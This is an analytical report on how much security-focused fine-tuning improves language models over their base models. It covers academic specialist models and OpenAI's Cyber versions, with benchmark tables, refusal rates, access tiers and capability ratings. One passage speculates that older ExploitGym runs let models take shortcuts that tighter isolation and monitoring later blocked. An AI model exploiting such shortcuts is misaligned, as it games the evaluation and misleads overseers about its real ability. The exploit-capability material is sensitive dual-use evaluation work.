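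### Five projects

Cisco, Trend Micro, IBM and the security company Dream each built one of the models below. A university team led by Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi built RedSage.

| Specialist | Base model | Security training data | Training stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus (Trend Micro) | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.8 billion tokens of web text and threat reports | Continued pretraining, then 835 examples of supervised fine-tuning |
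| Foundation-Sec-8B (Cisco) | Llama 3.1 8B, raw | 5.1 billion tokens of web text | Continued pretraining |
| CyberPal 2.0 (IBM) | Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B, raw; gpt-oss-20b | About 400,000 questions and answers, most of them rewritten with fuller reasoning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| RedSage 8B | Qwen3 8B, raw | 11.7 billion tokens of filtered web text, some of it general; curated pages; 266,000 conversations | Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning |
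| MiST (Dream) | Qwen3 8B, raw; Qwen3 32B, instruction-tuned | 1.3 billion tokens written by a language model from security documents | Continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning |

The next table shows each specialist model's gain over its base model. Every team averaged a different set of tests, so the averages can't be compared. Qwen3 8B, for example, averaged 48.6, 65.9 and 75.7 in three of the papers.

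| Specialist | Average, base to specialist | Gain | Share of errors removed | Gain on threat questions | Gain on root-cause mapping | Gain on CyberMetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Base | 59.4 to 62.5 | +3.1 | 8% | +2.6 | +8.7 | +1.0 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 70.9 to 73.8 | +2.9 | 10% | +3.9 | +9.0 | 0.0 |
| CyberPal 2.0 8B | 65.9 to 80.4 | +14.4 | 42% | +12.0 | +22.7 | +1.4 |
| RedSage 8B | 75.7 to 81.1 | +5.4 | 22% | +8.1 | +16.6 | +1.4 |
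| MiST 8B | 48.6 to 61.7 | +13.1 | 25% | +21.1 | +20.4 | Not tested |
| MiST 32B | 54.6 to 63.2 | +8.6 | 19% | +14.3 | +10.4 | Not tested |

All the specialist models improved at root-cause mapping, which means matching a flaw to the right catalogue entry. The four tested on CyberMetric barely changed on that test. Their base models already scored 85% to 89% on it, probably because standards and textbooks are common in general pretraining data. Fewer ordinary documents explain root-cause mapping.

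Public vulnerability records often list the correct entry, so a specialist model trained on them may have already seen the test answers. Dream removed the records used in the test before training MiST, and the 8B version still gained 20 points, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain most of its gain.

Cisco's summary says that Foundation-Sec-8B matches Llama 3.1 70B on certain tasks. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the two CTI-Bench tasks. But the larger model led by 7 points on CyberMetric and by 11 on SecBench, both knowledge tests. Foundation-Sec-8B also lost 2.4 points on a general exam.

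*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a later Cisco model that reasons before answering. On root-cause mapping, it scored 22.2 points higher than the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, but only 4.8 points higher than Cisco's earlier instruction-tuned security model. The 22.2-point gain reflects both security training and training to reason.

RedSage's measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) started from the raw Qwen3 8B but compared their finished model with the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions, which scored 75.7. They also tested the raw version with five worked examples in the prompt, and it scored 80.8, almost as high as the finished RedSage without examples. Continued pretraining, before any instruction tuning, added 3.8 points to the raw version's score when both models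 had the same five examples.

As in medicine, a better base model could help more than specialist training. On the same tests, Cisco's security training raised the raw Llama 3.1 8B's score from 75.4 to 76.9, but the raw Qwen3 8B, a newer general model, scored almost four points higher than Cisco's model.

### Is Primus's 15.88% a gain in points?

*Primus* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that continued pretraining improved the model's aggregate score by 15.9%. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) gives the same result as 15.88 percentage points, but the scores on Trend Micro's model page, *Llama-Primus-Base*, show that the improvement is relative.

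The aggregate isn't a percentage. It adds up six scores between 0 and 1, then subtracts the model's average error at rating how severe a vulnerability is. The total rose from 2.294 to 2.658:

(2.658 − 2.294) / 2.294 = 15.9%

Subtracting the severity error makes the starting total smaller and the relative gain larger. About half of the rise in the total came from the fall in that error, from 1.27 to 1.09. The other six scores rose on average from 59.4% to 62.5%, a gain of 3.1 points. Reading the 15.88% relative gain as percentage points would overstate the effect of the training about fivefold.

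Trend Micro trained another Primus model, Primus-Reasoning, on worked solutions to CTI-Bench questions. Weerawardhena and colleagues found exact matches in its training data for 83% of the benchmark's root-cause questions, so its CTI-Bench scores are weak evidence of how it would handle new flaws.

### How Dream trained MiST

Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026), in *MiST*, give the most detailed breakdown of where a security model's gains came from. The training had four steps:

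1. The team collected 65 million tokens of security documents, including vulnerability records, catalogues of attack methods and official standards.
2. A general Qwen model rewrote them as paraphrases, textbook chapters, short questions with answers, and explanations. This produced 936 million tokens, which the team used for continued pretraining along with 40 million tokens of general instructions.
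3. Supervised fine-tuning used another 1.55 billion tokens. About 23% came from conversations about security, and the rest were general instructions.
4. Preference tuning used general data only.

The whole process took about seven hours for the 8B model and 43 hours for the 32B model, on one machine with eight high-end chips.

Ovadia and colleagues report average gains of 13.1 points at 8B and 8.6 at 32B, or 27.0% and 15.8% in relative terms. Dividing the points by the relative gain gives the base model's average:

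8B: 13.1 / 0.270 = 48.5

32B: 8.6 / 0.158 = 54.4

The published averages are 48.6 and 54.6, and rounding explains the difference.

The team also trained an 8B version without the continued pretraining, which helps separate the effects of the stages.

| 8B model | Average on 13 tests |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned by Alibaba | 48.6 |
| Raw Qwen3 8B after MiST's supervised fine-tuning alone | 57.6 |
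| The same, with continued pretraining first | 62.4 |
| Finished MiST, after preference tuning | 61.7 |

Continued pretraining added 4.8 points. This is the study's most clearly isolated effect, because the versions with and without it then had identical supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning lowered the score by 0.7 points. The other nine points, more than two-thirds of the total gain, came with supervised fine-tuning alone, although Ovadia and colleagues emphasize the continued pretraining more.

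That nine-point gain is harder to interpret because it comes from comparing two tunings of the same raw model, Alibaba's and Dream's, and three-quarters of Dream's data had nothing to do with security. A version tuned only on the general data would have shown how much of the gain came from learning security, but the team didn't report one.

Rewriting the documents seems to have helped. The team trained another 8B model on about 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary security text, more than twice as much as MiST used at this stage, and then gave it the same supervised fine-tuning. MiST did better than this model on nearly every test.

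Security training didn't reduce MiST's general ability, as chemistry training did for models such as ether0. Its average on four general tests rose from 82.5 to 85.8 at 8B, and from 89.1 to 90.7 at 32B. Its gains on security tests don't seem to come from refusing fewer requests. When asked to help with attacks, the finished 8B model responded safely 85.3% of the time, compared with 75.8% for Qwen3 8B.

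### Gains at 8B and 32B

MiST's gain was smaller at 32B than at 8B, both in points and as a share of errors, as one would expect if specialist training helps stronger models less. But Dream also started from different kinds of model, using the raw Qwen3 8B for the smaller one and an instruction-tuned Qwen3 32B for the larger, because no raw Qwen3 32B was publicly available.

To check how much the starting version mattered, the team also trained an 8B model from the instruction-tuned version. It scored 60.4, a gain of 11.8 points that removed 23% of the errors. When both sizes started from instruction-tuned versions, training therefore removed 23% of the 8B model's errors and 19% of the other model's, compared with 25% and 19% in the original comparison.

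One test, identifying the attack techniques in a description, had a large effect on both average gains. Qwen3 8B scored 9.4 on it and MiST 8B scored 57.3, which accounts for 3.7 points of the 8B model's 13.1-point average gain. At 32B, the score rose from 26.0 to 55.2. Without this test, the smaller model would still have the larger average gain, at 10.2 points compared with 6.9.

Qwen3 32B scored six points higher than Qwen3 8B before training, but MiST 32B scored only 1.5 points higher than MiST 8B. Both MiST models were trained on the same material, written by a fairly small general model, and the larger one may have had less to learn from it.

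The results for CyberPal 2.0 are less clear. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of the model on the same data.

| Size | Base model's average | CyberPal 2.0's average | Gain over the base | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 65.2 | 72.7 | +7.5 | 22% |
| 8B | 65.9 | 80.4 | +14.4 | 42% |
| 14B | 69.6 | 81.8 | +12.2 | 40% |
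| 20B | 70.9 | 80.3 | +9.5 | 32% |

Fine-tuning helped the smallest model least and removed about the same share of errors from the 8B and 14B models. The 20B model comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, so its lower figure may have little to do with size. The two projects give only weak evidence that gains shrink as models grow, and neither included a model larger than 32B.

Some of CyberPal's improvement is probably specific to IBM's own tests. Levi's group at IBM introduced five of the nine tests in earlier work. The 8B model gained an average of 16.6 points on those five and 11.7 on the other four.

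The version of the base model mattered much more for CyberPal than for MiST. Across three tests, CyberPal 8B gained 15.2 points when IBM trained it from the raw Qwen3 8B, but only 5.6 when IBM used the same recipe on the instruction-tuned version. On root-cause mapping, the gain fell from 22.7 points to 1.9. Customers of a fine-tuning service normally get a model the developer has already tuned, so the larger gains may overstate what they could achieve with similar data.

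### Claims to match frontier models

According to the CyberPal paper's summary, its 20B model outperformed GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model from Google. All four date from April 2025 or earlier. The claim covers only root-cause mapping, where CyberPal scored 87.4% and Sec-Gemini 86.1%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. On CTI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, Sec-Gemini led 86.3% to 75.7%. Sec-Gemini could look up current threat information.

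Two of the other projects tested newer general models. The table puts their results beside IBM's.

| Model | Tested by | Threat questions | Root-cause mapping | SecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Suryanto and colleagues | 76.5 | 74.2 | 83.0 |
| RedSage 8B | Suryanto and colleagues | 70.8 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Ovadia and colleagues | 73.9 | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| MiST 32B | Ovadia and colleagues | 82.7 | 76.3 | 76.0 |
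| CyberPal 2.0 20B | Ovadia and colleagues | 73.8 | 72.8 | 67.1 |
| CyberPal 2.0 20B | Levi and colleagues | 75.7 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

CyberPal scored almost 15 points lower on root-cause mapping when Dream ran the test than when IBM did. It is far ahead of GPT-5 with IBM's score but slightly behind with Dream's. IBM asked for step-by-step reasoning, while Dream turned off reasoning modes wherever it could. IBM also seems to have used about 2,000 questions, twice as many as Dream.

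MiST 32B has the strongest evidence of beating a general model at threat intelligence. Under the same conditions, it led GPT-5.4-mini by nine points on the multiple-choice questions and by three on root-cause mapping. But its lead across all 13 tests was only two points, and GPT-5.4-mini is a small, cheap version of GPT-5.4 that was tested with its reasoning mode off. A security team choosing a model to run on its own machines could reasonably prefer MiST. Dream didn't test any of the frontier models of 2026, so the result doesn't show that MiST matches them.

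GPT-5, a frontier model when it came out in August 2025, scored higher than RedSage on all three tests in the table. It averaged 86.3 across Suryanto and colleagues' nine tests, about five points higher than RedSage.

### Beyond exam questions

The specialist models did much worse on tests closer to security work. In PrimeVul, a model is given two versions of a real function, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw fixed, and must classify both correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. MiST 8B got 10.3% and MiST 32B got 8.6%. A model can score below chance by failing to distinguish the two versions and giving both the same answer.

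Ovadia and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on PrimeVul's own training examples. MiST 8B's score rose to 16.3%, while Qwen3 8B's went from 2.2% to 2.8%, so security training had made MiST a better starting point. The best score from any of these models was still only 21.3%, which MiST 32B reached after fine-tuning when prompted to reason step by step.

CyberPal's advantage also shrank on questions that required reasoning about full threat reports. The 14B model got 45.1% right, 1.5 points more than its base, while the 8B model scored 4.3 points below its base. GPT-4o got 53.6%. IBM left out the companion test on malware analysis because its prompts can run to 128,000 tokens and the CyberPal models had trained on examples of at most 8,000.

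CyberPal models also wrote less secure code than their base models. In tests where a model had to avoid copying unsafe programming habits, pass rates fell by an average of 6.5 points across the four sizes. Levi and colleagues suggest this is partly because the base models had extra safety training that CyberPal did not.

None of the five projects' main results measures whether a model can carry out a long task with security tools. Capture-the-flag exercises come closer to measuring this, because the player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Mayoral-Vilches cites a 13.1-point gain over baselines for the open model Cyber-Zero on three sets of these exercises. Mayoral-Vilches also cites a rise from 35% to 88% on cryptography exercises for a Llama 3.1 8B model allowed eight attempts at each.

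## OpenAI's cybersecurity versions of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

The makers of the small open security models mostly measured gains on questions about security. OpenAI tests its security models on practical security tasks, such as reproducing a known flaw in a program or finding a new one. Between May and November 2026, it released security versions of three general models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each OpenAI's flagship when released. OpenAI trained the first security version mainly to refuse less, which makes it possible, on at least one test, to separate a model's willingness to help from its ability.

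### Filters, refusals and access levels

Filters outside a general model block security requests that look dangerous, and the model itself is trained to refuse some. Both hinder legitimate work, because a company testing its own defences asks for much the same things as an attacker.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders got it with looser filters, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separately trained version. In OpenAI's example, the standard model refused to write a demonstration attack on a flaw that was already public. GPT-5.5 with looser filters wrote one but refused to try it on a live system, and GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted both requests.

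In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders a general model without the outside filters, and Daybreak Red gives them the security-trained models. Comparing the standard model with the same model on Daybreak Blue therefore shows the effect of the filters. Differences between Blue and Red are harder to interpret, because the security-trained model may both refuse less and be more capable.

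### The May preview and the June release

OpenAI used three main tests for GPT-5.5-Cyber. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in software. ExploitGym tests whether it can write a working exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to take control of the program. SEC-bench Pro has longer tasks, in which the model has to find flaws in complex software and prove that they are real.

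The preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber came out on May 7, two weeks after GPT-5.5. OpenAI wrote at the time that it had trained the preview primarily to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. The preview scored 81.9% on CyberGym, according to the news site myainews, and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. CyberGym tests models on a little over 1,500 software flaws, so the two models were one or two flaws apart.

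OpenAI released the full version on June 22 and described it as more permissive and more capable. The table's scores come from OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, June | Gain over the base | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8 | 85.6 | +3.8 | 21% |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1 | 69.8 | +6.7 | 18% |
| ExploitGym | 25.95 | 39.5 | +13.55 | 18% |

The training raised the score by more than three times as many points on ExploitGym as on CyberGym, but it removed about a fifth of the errors on each of the three tests. The gains in points differ mostly because GPT-5.5 made more errors on ExploitGym to begin with.

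The preview was trained to refuse less than GPT-5.5 but didn't score higher on CyberGym, which suggests that refusals weren't holding down GPT-5.5's score. Either GPT-5.5 rarely refused CyberGym tasks or OpenAI had tested it with safeguards loose enough not to affect the score. Nearly all of the 3.8-point gain in June therefore probably came from added ability. The gain is also larger than chance would explain, since the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points with 1,500 flaws.

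ExploitGym has no such control. Writing working exploits is closer to what GPT-5.5 refuses to do, and OpenAI didn't say which level of access GPT-5.5 had in the June test. Refusals could explain the entire gain only if GPT-5.5 had refused about 34% of the tasks and done as well as GPT-5.5-Cyber on the rest. A 10% refusal rate would explain about three of the 14 points. Some of the gain probably comes from greater ability, given the results on the other two tests, but the published scores don't show how much.

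### GPT-5.6-Cyber completes far more requests

GPT-5.6-Cyber followed on August 10, built from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the training aimed to improve performance on certain specialised tasks and to reduce refusals of higher-risk requests that have legitimate uses. To measure refusals, OpenAI built a set of advanced security requests and counted how often each model responded.

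| Model | Access | Requests completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, filters removed | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0 |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol itself still refused nearly all of them. Training the model to refuse less raised the completion rate by 93 percentage points, but that rate doesn't measure how good the answers were.

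In OpenAI's tests of ability, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym and at finding new flaws in current open-source projects and judging how serious they were. Sol did better on a test that scores both finding flaws and writing good reports about them. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed reports. Both models beat GPT-5.5-Cyber on that test, so Sol, the general model, had overtaken the previous security model there within two months.

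Sol also came first on ExploitBench, a harder test similar to ExploitGym, in which the target has more of its protections switched on and the model gets less information about the flaw. Sol's lead over GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed when the test allowed 600 turns, or steps of work, instead of the standard 300. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, which is more of a disadvantage when turns are limited. This longer reasoning may also account for some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead on other tests, since OpenAI ran every model at its highest reasoning level without matching how many tokens each one used.

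Sol came first on ExploitBench with Daybreak Blue access, the same access with which it had completed only 2% of the advanced requests. It couldn't have come first if it had refused ExploitBench tasks nearly as often. How often a model refuses evidently depends on how the request is worded, and a controlled exercise seems to trigger far fewer refusals than a bare request for an attack tool. The 93-point change in completion rate therefore can't be used to correct the ability scores.

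### Why the ExploitGym scores went down

GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1% on ExploitGym, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). That is about seven points below the 39.5% OpenAI reported in June for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber, which at first sight makes the newer model look worse.

According to a footnote in the August announcement, OpenAI used a new internal version of ExploitGym, run in isolated environments with tighter security and strict monitoring for misbehaviour. The announcement also says that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed GPT-5.5-Cyber. If 32.1% was the higher of the two scores, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored less than that on the new version, at least seven points below its June result. The tighter isolation may have blocked shortcuts that the older version allowed, though this is a guess.

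The scores and gains from June therefore can't be compared directly with later ones. The gain was more than 13 points for GPT-5.5-Cyber and about two points for GPT-5.6-Cyber, but part of that drop may come from the harder test.

### GPT-6 Cyber

On November 5, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a security version of GPT-6 Astra, to a select group of Daybreak Red customers. GPT-6 Astra had come out two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model was trained both to find and confirm exploitable flaws and to stay within the limits that researchers set.

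GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym. Astra had scored 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3% in OpenAI's September results, which noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces. The table puts the three generations side by side. Its last column gives the share of tasks the general model would have to have refused for refusals to explain the whole gain, assuming it did as well as the security model on the rest:

refusal rate needed = 1 − (general model's score / security model's score)

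| General model and security version | General model | Security version | Gain over the base | Share of errors removed | Refusal rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, June version of the test | 25.95 | 39.5 | +13.55 | 18% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, new version | 30.3 | 32.1 | +1.8 | 3% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, new version | 42.4 | 48.5 | +6.1 | 11% | 13% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber's 1.8-point lead on ExploitGym is too small to be convincing. If each model tried each task once, it would take about 5,100 tasks to distinguish a lead of that size, at this score level, from chance. It would take about 510 for GPT-6 Cyber's 6.1-point lead.

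Refusals could still account for some of the GPT-6 Cyber gain, depending on the access Astra had when OpenAI tested it. Both outside filters and refusals trained into the model can limit that access. According to noze, OpenAI measured Astra's highest security scores without its production safeguards. If that also applied to the 42.4%, outside filters couldn't explain the gap, but trained refusals still could. Refusing about one task in eight would be enough to produce the whole gap. A fair test would use a copy of Astra trained only to be more permissive, as OpenAI had done with GPT-5.5 in May.

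OpenAI's most striking figure for GPT-6 Cyber comes from a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous general model. With the same research harness, GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 Linux flaws and Sol for 166, nearly a sixfold difference. This doesn't isolate the effect of security training, because the difference also includes everything OpenAI improved between Sol and Astra, the general model to which the security training was added. On ExploitGym, which has scores for all three models, Astra scored 12.1 points higher than Sol, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 18.2 points higher than Sol.

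### Irregular finds little difference from Astra

Irregular, a company that tests AI models on attack tasks, compared GPT-6 Cyber with Astra on 288 challenges. GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 and Astra solved 96. The margin of error on that difference is about 22 challenges, so the result is effectively a tie. GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks.

Irregular's test is the best evidence against a large general gain from the security training, because OpenAI didn't run it and both models faced the same challenges. It doesn't contradict the ExploitGym result. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber specifically for exploit development, and if it trained GPT-6 Cyber the same way, ExploitGym would be closer to that training than Irregular's broader challenges are. GPT-5-Codex similarly gained 17 points on large refactoring jobs, which OpenAI had trained it for, but less than two on ordinary bug fixes.

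The better results on long tasks are consistent with the August ExploitBench results, where GPT-5.6-Cyber closed some of the gap with Sol when it had twice as many turns. Security training may mainly help models keep making progress on hard problems, but the evidence for this is only two results from different models and tests.

### How much each new general model added

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an earlier round of tests that compared one general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the next, GPT-6 Astra. The tests used FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real, current software and hardware. In some challenges the model has to discover a new flaw, and in others it has to use a known one in a realistic set-up. The challenges have no planted flaws and no intended way in. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

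Irregular had sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 63 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 |
| Hard | 17 | 39 |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since Sol solved about the same share of challenges at the first three levels and Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. Overall, Astra clearly improved on Sol, solving 52 more challenges, while GPT-6 Cyber solved six fewer than Astra on the later set. The two sets differ, and Astra's success rate fell from 38% on the first to 33% on the second, but that drop is too small to explain why Astra improved on Sol and GPT-6 Cyber didn't improve on Astra.

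The next table shows the scores for Sol and Astra. In CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's tests, a model must carry out a simulated attack from planning to completion. In SRE-Bench, it must work out what a compiled program does without seeing the source code.

| Test | Run by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Generation gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | OpenAI | 30.3 | 42.4 | +12.1 | 17% |
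| SEC-bench Pro | OpenAI | 79.1 | 85.4 | +6.3 | 30% |
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | 55.9 | 88.0 | +32.1 | 73% |
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | 78.5 | 100.0 | +21.5 | 100% |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | 15.0 | 38.1 | +23.0 | 27% |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | 27 | 59 | +32 | 44% |

ExploitGym is the only test with scores for every model since August. Moving from Sol to Astra raised the score by twice as many points as the security training that turned Astra into GPT-6 Cyber, and by almost seven times as many as the training that turned Sol into GPT-5.6-Cyber. Astra, a general model, also scored ten points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had released 24 days before Astra.

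GPT-5.6 Sol also appears to have improved on GPT-5.5 by more than GPT-5.5's security version did on SEC-bench Pro. GPT-5.5 scored 63.1% and its security version 69.8% in June, and Sol scored 79.1% in September's results, which are gains of 6.7 points for the security version and 16 for Sol. Sol's gain is less certain because OpenAI may have changed how it ran this test over the summer, as it did with ExploitGym. Sol also did better than GPT-5.5 in a simulated attack on a company network. According to OpenAI, Sol completed all 32 steps in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. With so few attempts, two equally good models would produce a gap that wide about 7% of the time.

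In Irregular's suite of short, well-defined challenges, Astra was barely better than Sol at avoiding detection, succeeding 52% of the time compared with 51%. In the other two parts of the suite, Astra scored 100%, up from Sol's 94% and 85%.

Astra solved all of ExploitBench, so the full benchmark can't show how much security training adds. On a set of ExploitBench problems dated June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 11.5%. If the dates are when the flaws became public, the models' training data probably included less about them, and this set would be better for comparing Astra with GPT-6 Cyber.

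The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found an even larger gap between generations on Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra and its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. The institute tested all three models with their security safeguards disabled, so outside filters can't explain the difference, though Sol's own trained refusals might have played some part.

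### Claude Mythos as a comparison

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models were the main rivals to OpenAI's security models in the first half of 2026. In April, a month before OpenAI released any version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's earlier network simulation. Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. That was two points above GPT-5.5 and 1.8 points below the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

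On a test of about 1,500 flaws, chance could explain either gap. OpenAI's claim to the highest CyberGym score from a single model was accurate, but security training had not given GPT-5.5-Cyber a clear lead over Mythos 5. The scores compare two companies' models, so they can't be used to separate the effects of general training and security training on Mythos's skill. Separating them would require a version of Mythos trained without the security data, or Anthropic's records of what it was trained on.

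### The Critical rating

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. OpenAI said in July that Sol could find flaws and produce pieces of exploits, but that in its tests Sol couldn't carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself.

Before releasing GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI checked whether the security training had pushed the model over the Critical threshold. It concluded that the model had improved on some of the specialised tasks it was trained for, but not enough to reach Critical, and kept the rating at High. A safety case for a fine-tuned model needs this check, but few developers have publicly described making it.

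Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August that it could no longer rule out this level for the unfinished model, and that it delayed the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, confirms the rating. Irregular was a little more cautious. It found that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

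The rise from High to Critical came with Astra, the general model behind GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber is also rated Critical, which news coverage presented as a rise from the High rating of GPT-5.6-Cyber. In both generations, OpenAI gave the security version the same rating as the general model it came from, as it did with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in biology. The levels are broad, so a model could improve without its rating changing.

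Of the two Critical models, OpenAI nevertheless released only Astra widely, with stronger safeguards than earlier models had. According to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026), GPT-6 Cyber went to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could strengthen attacks in the wrong hands. GPT-6 Cyber leads Astra by six points on one test and ties it on another, so the case for keeping it from the public probably rests more on which requests it will carry out than on any abilities Astra lacks.

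## Whether the gains have narrowed

GPT-6 Cyber beat its base model on ExploitGym by six points in November 2026. Five years earlier, the first Codex had beaten its base model on HumanEval by 29 points. Comparisons like this suggest that fine-tuning adds less as general models improve. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), a guide for political scientists, makes that argument explicitly, but only about small text classifiers and continued pretraining on a field's documents. It still recommends fine-tuning the latest general model on the task itself.

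"Narrowing" can mean that fine-tuning adds less to the base model than it used to, that specialist models have fallen behind the best general models, or that the next general model now brings a larger improvement than fine-tuning does. A specialist model can fall behind even if fine-tuning adds as much as it used to, so each claim needs its own evidence.

The table includes only specialist models whose base model has a published score on the same test. The last column gives the best other general model in the same comparison. In some cases, that model was released after the specialist.

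| Date | Specialist | Base model | Test | Base | Specialist | Gain | Errors removed | Best other general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Codex 12B | GPT 12B | HumanEval | 0.0 | 28.8 | +28.8 | 29% | 11.6 (GPT-J) |
| Sep 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | 72.8 | 74.5 | +1.7 | 6% | – |
| Sep 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5 | OpenAI's refactoring test | 33.9 | 51.3 | +17.4 | 26% | – |
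| Mar 2026 | Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | CursorBench 3.1 | 31.9 | 52.2 | +20.3 | 30% | 72.9 (Claude Fable 5) |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | CursorBench 3.1 | 31.9 | 63.2 | +31.3 | 46% | 72.9 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Dec 2022 | Med-PaLM | Flan-PaLM | MedQA | 67.6 | 67.2 | −0.4 | −1% | – |
| 2023 | Med42-v1-70B | Llama 2 70B | *New England Journal* cases | 43.5 | 56.5 | +13.0 | 23% | 74.6 (Llama 3 70B) |
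| 2024 | OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B | *New England Journal* cases | 74.6 | 74.1 | −0.5 | −2% | – |
| 2025 | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | MedQA | 50.7 | 64.4 | +13.7 | 28% | – |
| 2025 | MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | MedQA | 74.9 | 87.7 | +12.8 | 51% | – |
| 2025 | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Microscope slides | 37.1 | 69.8 | +32.7 | 52% | 42.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| 2026 | German medical model | Mistral 7B | Four German tests | 49.7 | 56.5 | +6.7 | 13% | – |
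| 2026 | German medical model | Mistral Small 24B | Four German tests | 71.9 | 74.9 | +3.0 | 11% | – |
| Dec 2026 | MedGemma 2 26B | Gemma 4 26B | MedAgentBench | 81.3 | 86.3 | +5.0 | 27% | – |
| Jun 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | LifeSciBench | 58.8 | 63.4 | +4.6 | 11% | – |
| Jun 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | TroubleshootingBench | 44.1 | 53.3 | +9.2 | 16% | 49.6 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| 2024 | LlaSMol | Mistral 7B | Reaction products | 0.0 | 63.3 | +63.3 | 63% | 3.7 (Claude 3 Opus) |
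| 2025 | TxGemma 27B | Gemma 2 27B | Drug entry into the brain (AUROC × 100) | 54.6 | 90.7 | +36.1 | 80% | – |
| 2025 | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Security average | 70.9 | 73.8 | +2.9 | 10% | – |
| 2025 | CyberPal 2.0 8B | Qwen3 8B | Security average | 65.9 | 80.4 | +14.4 | 42% | – |
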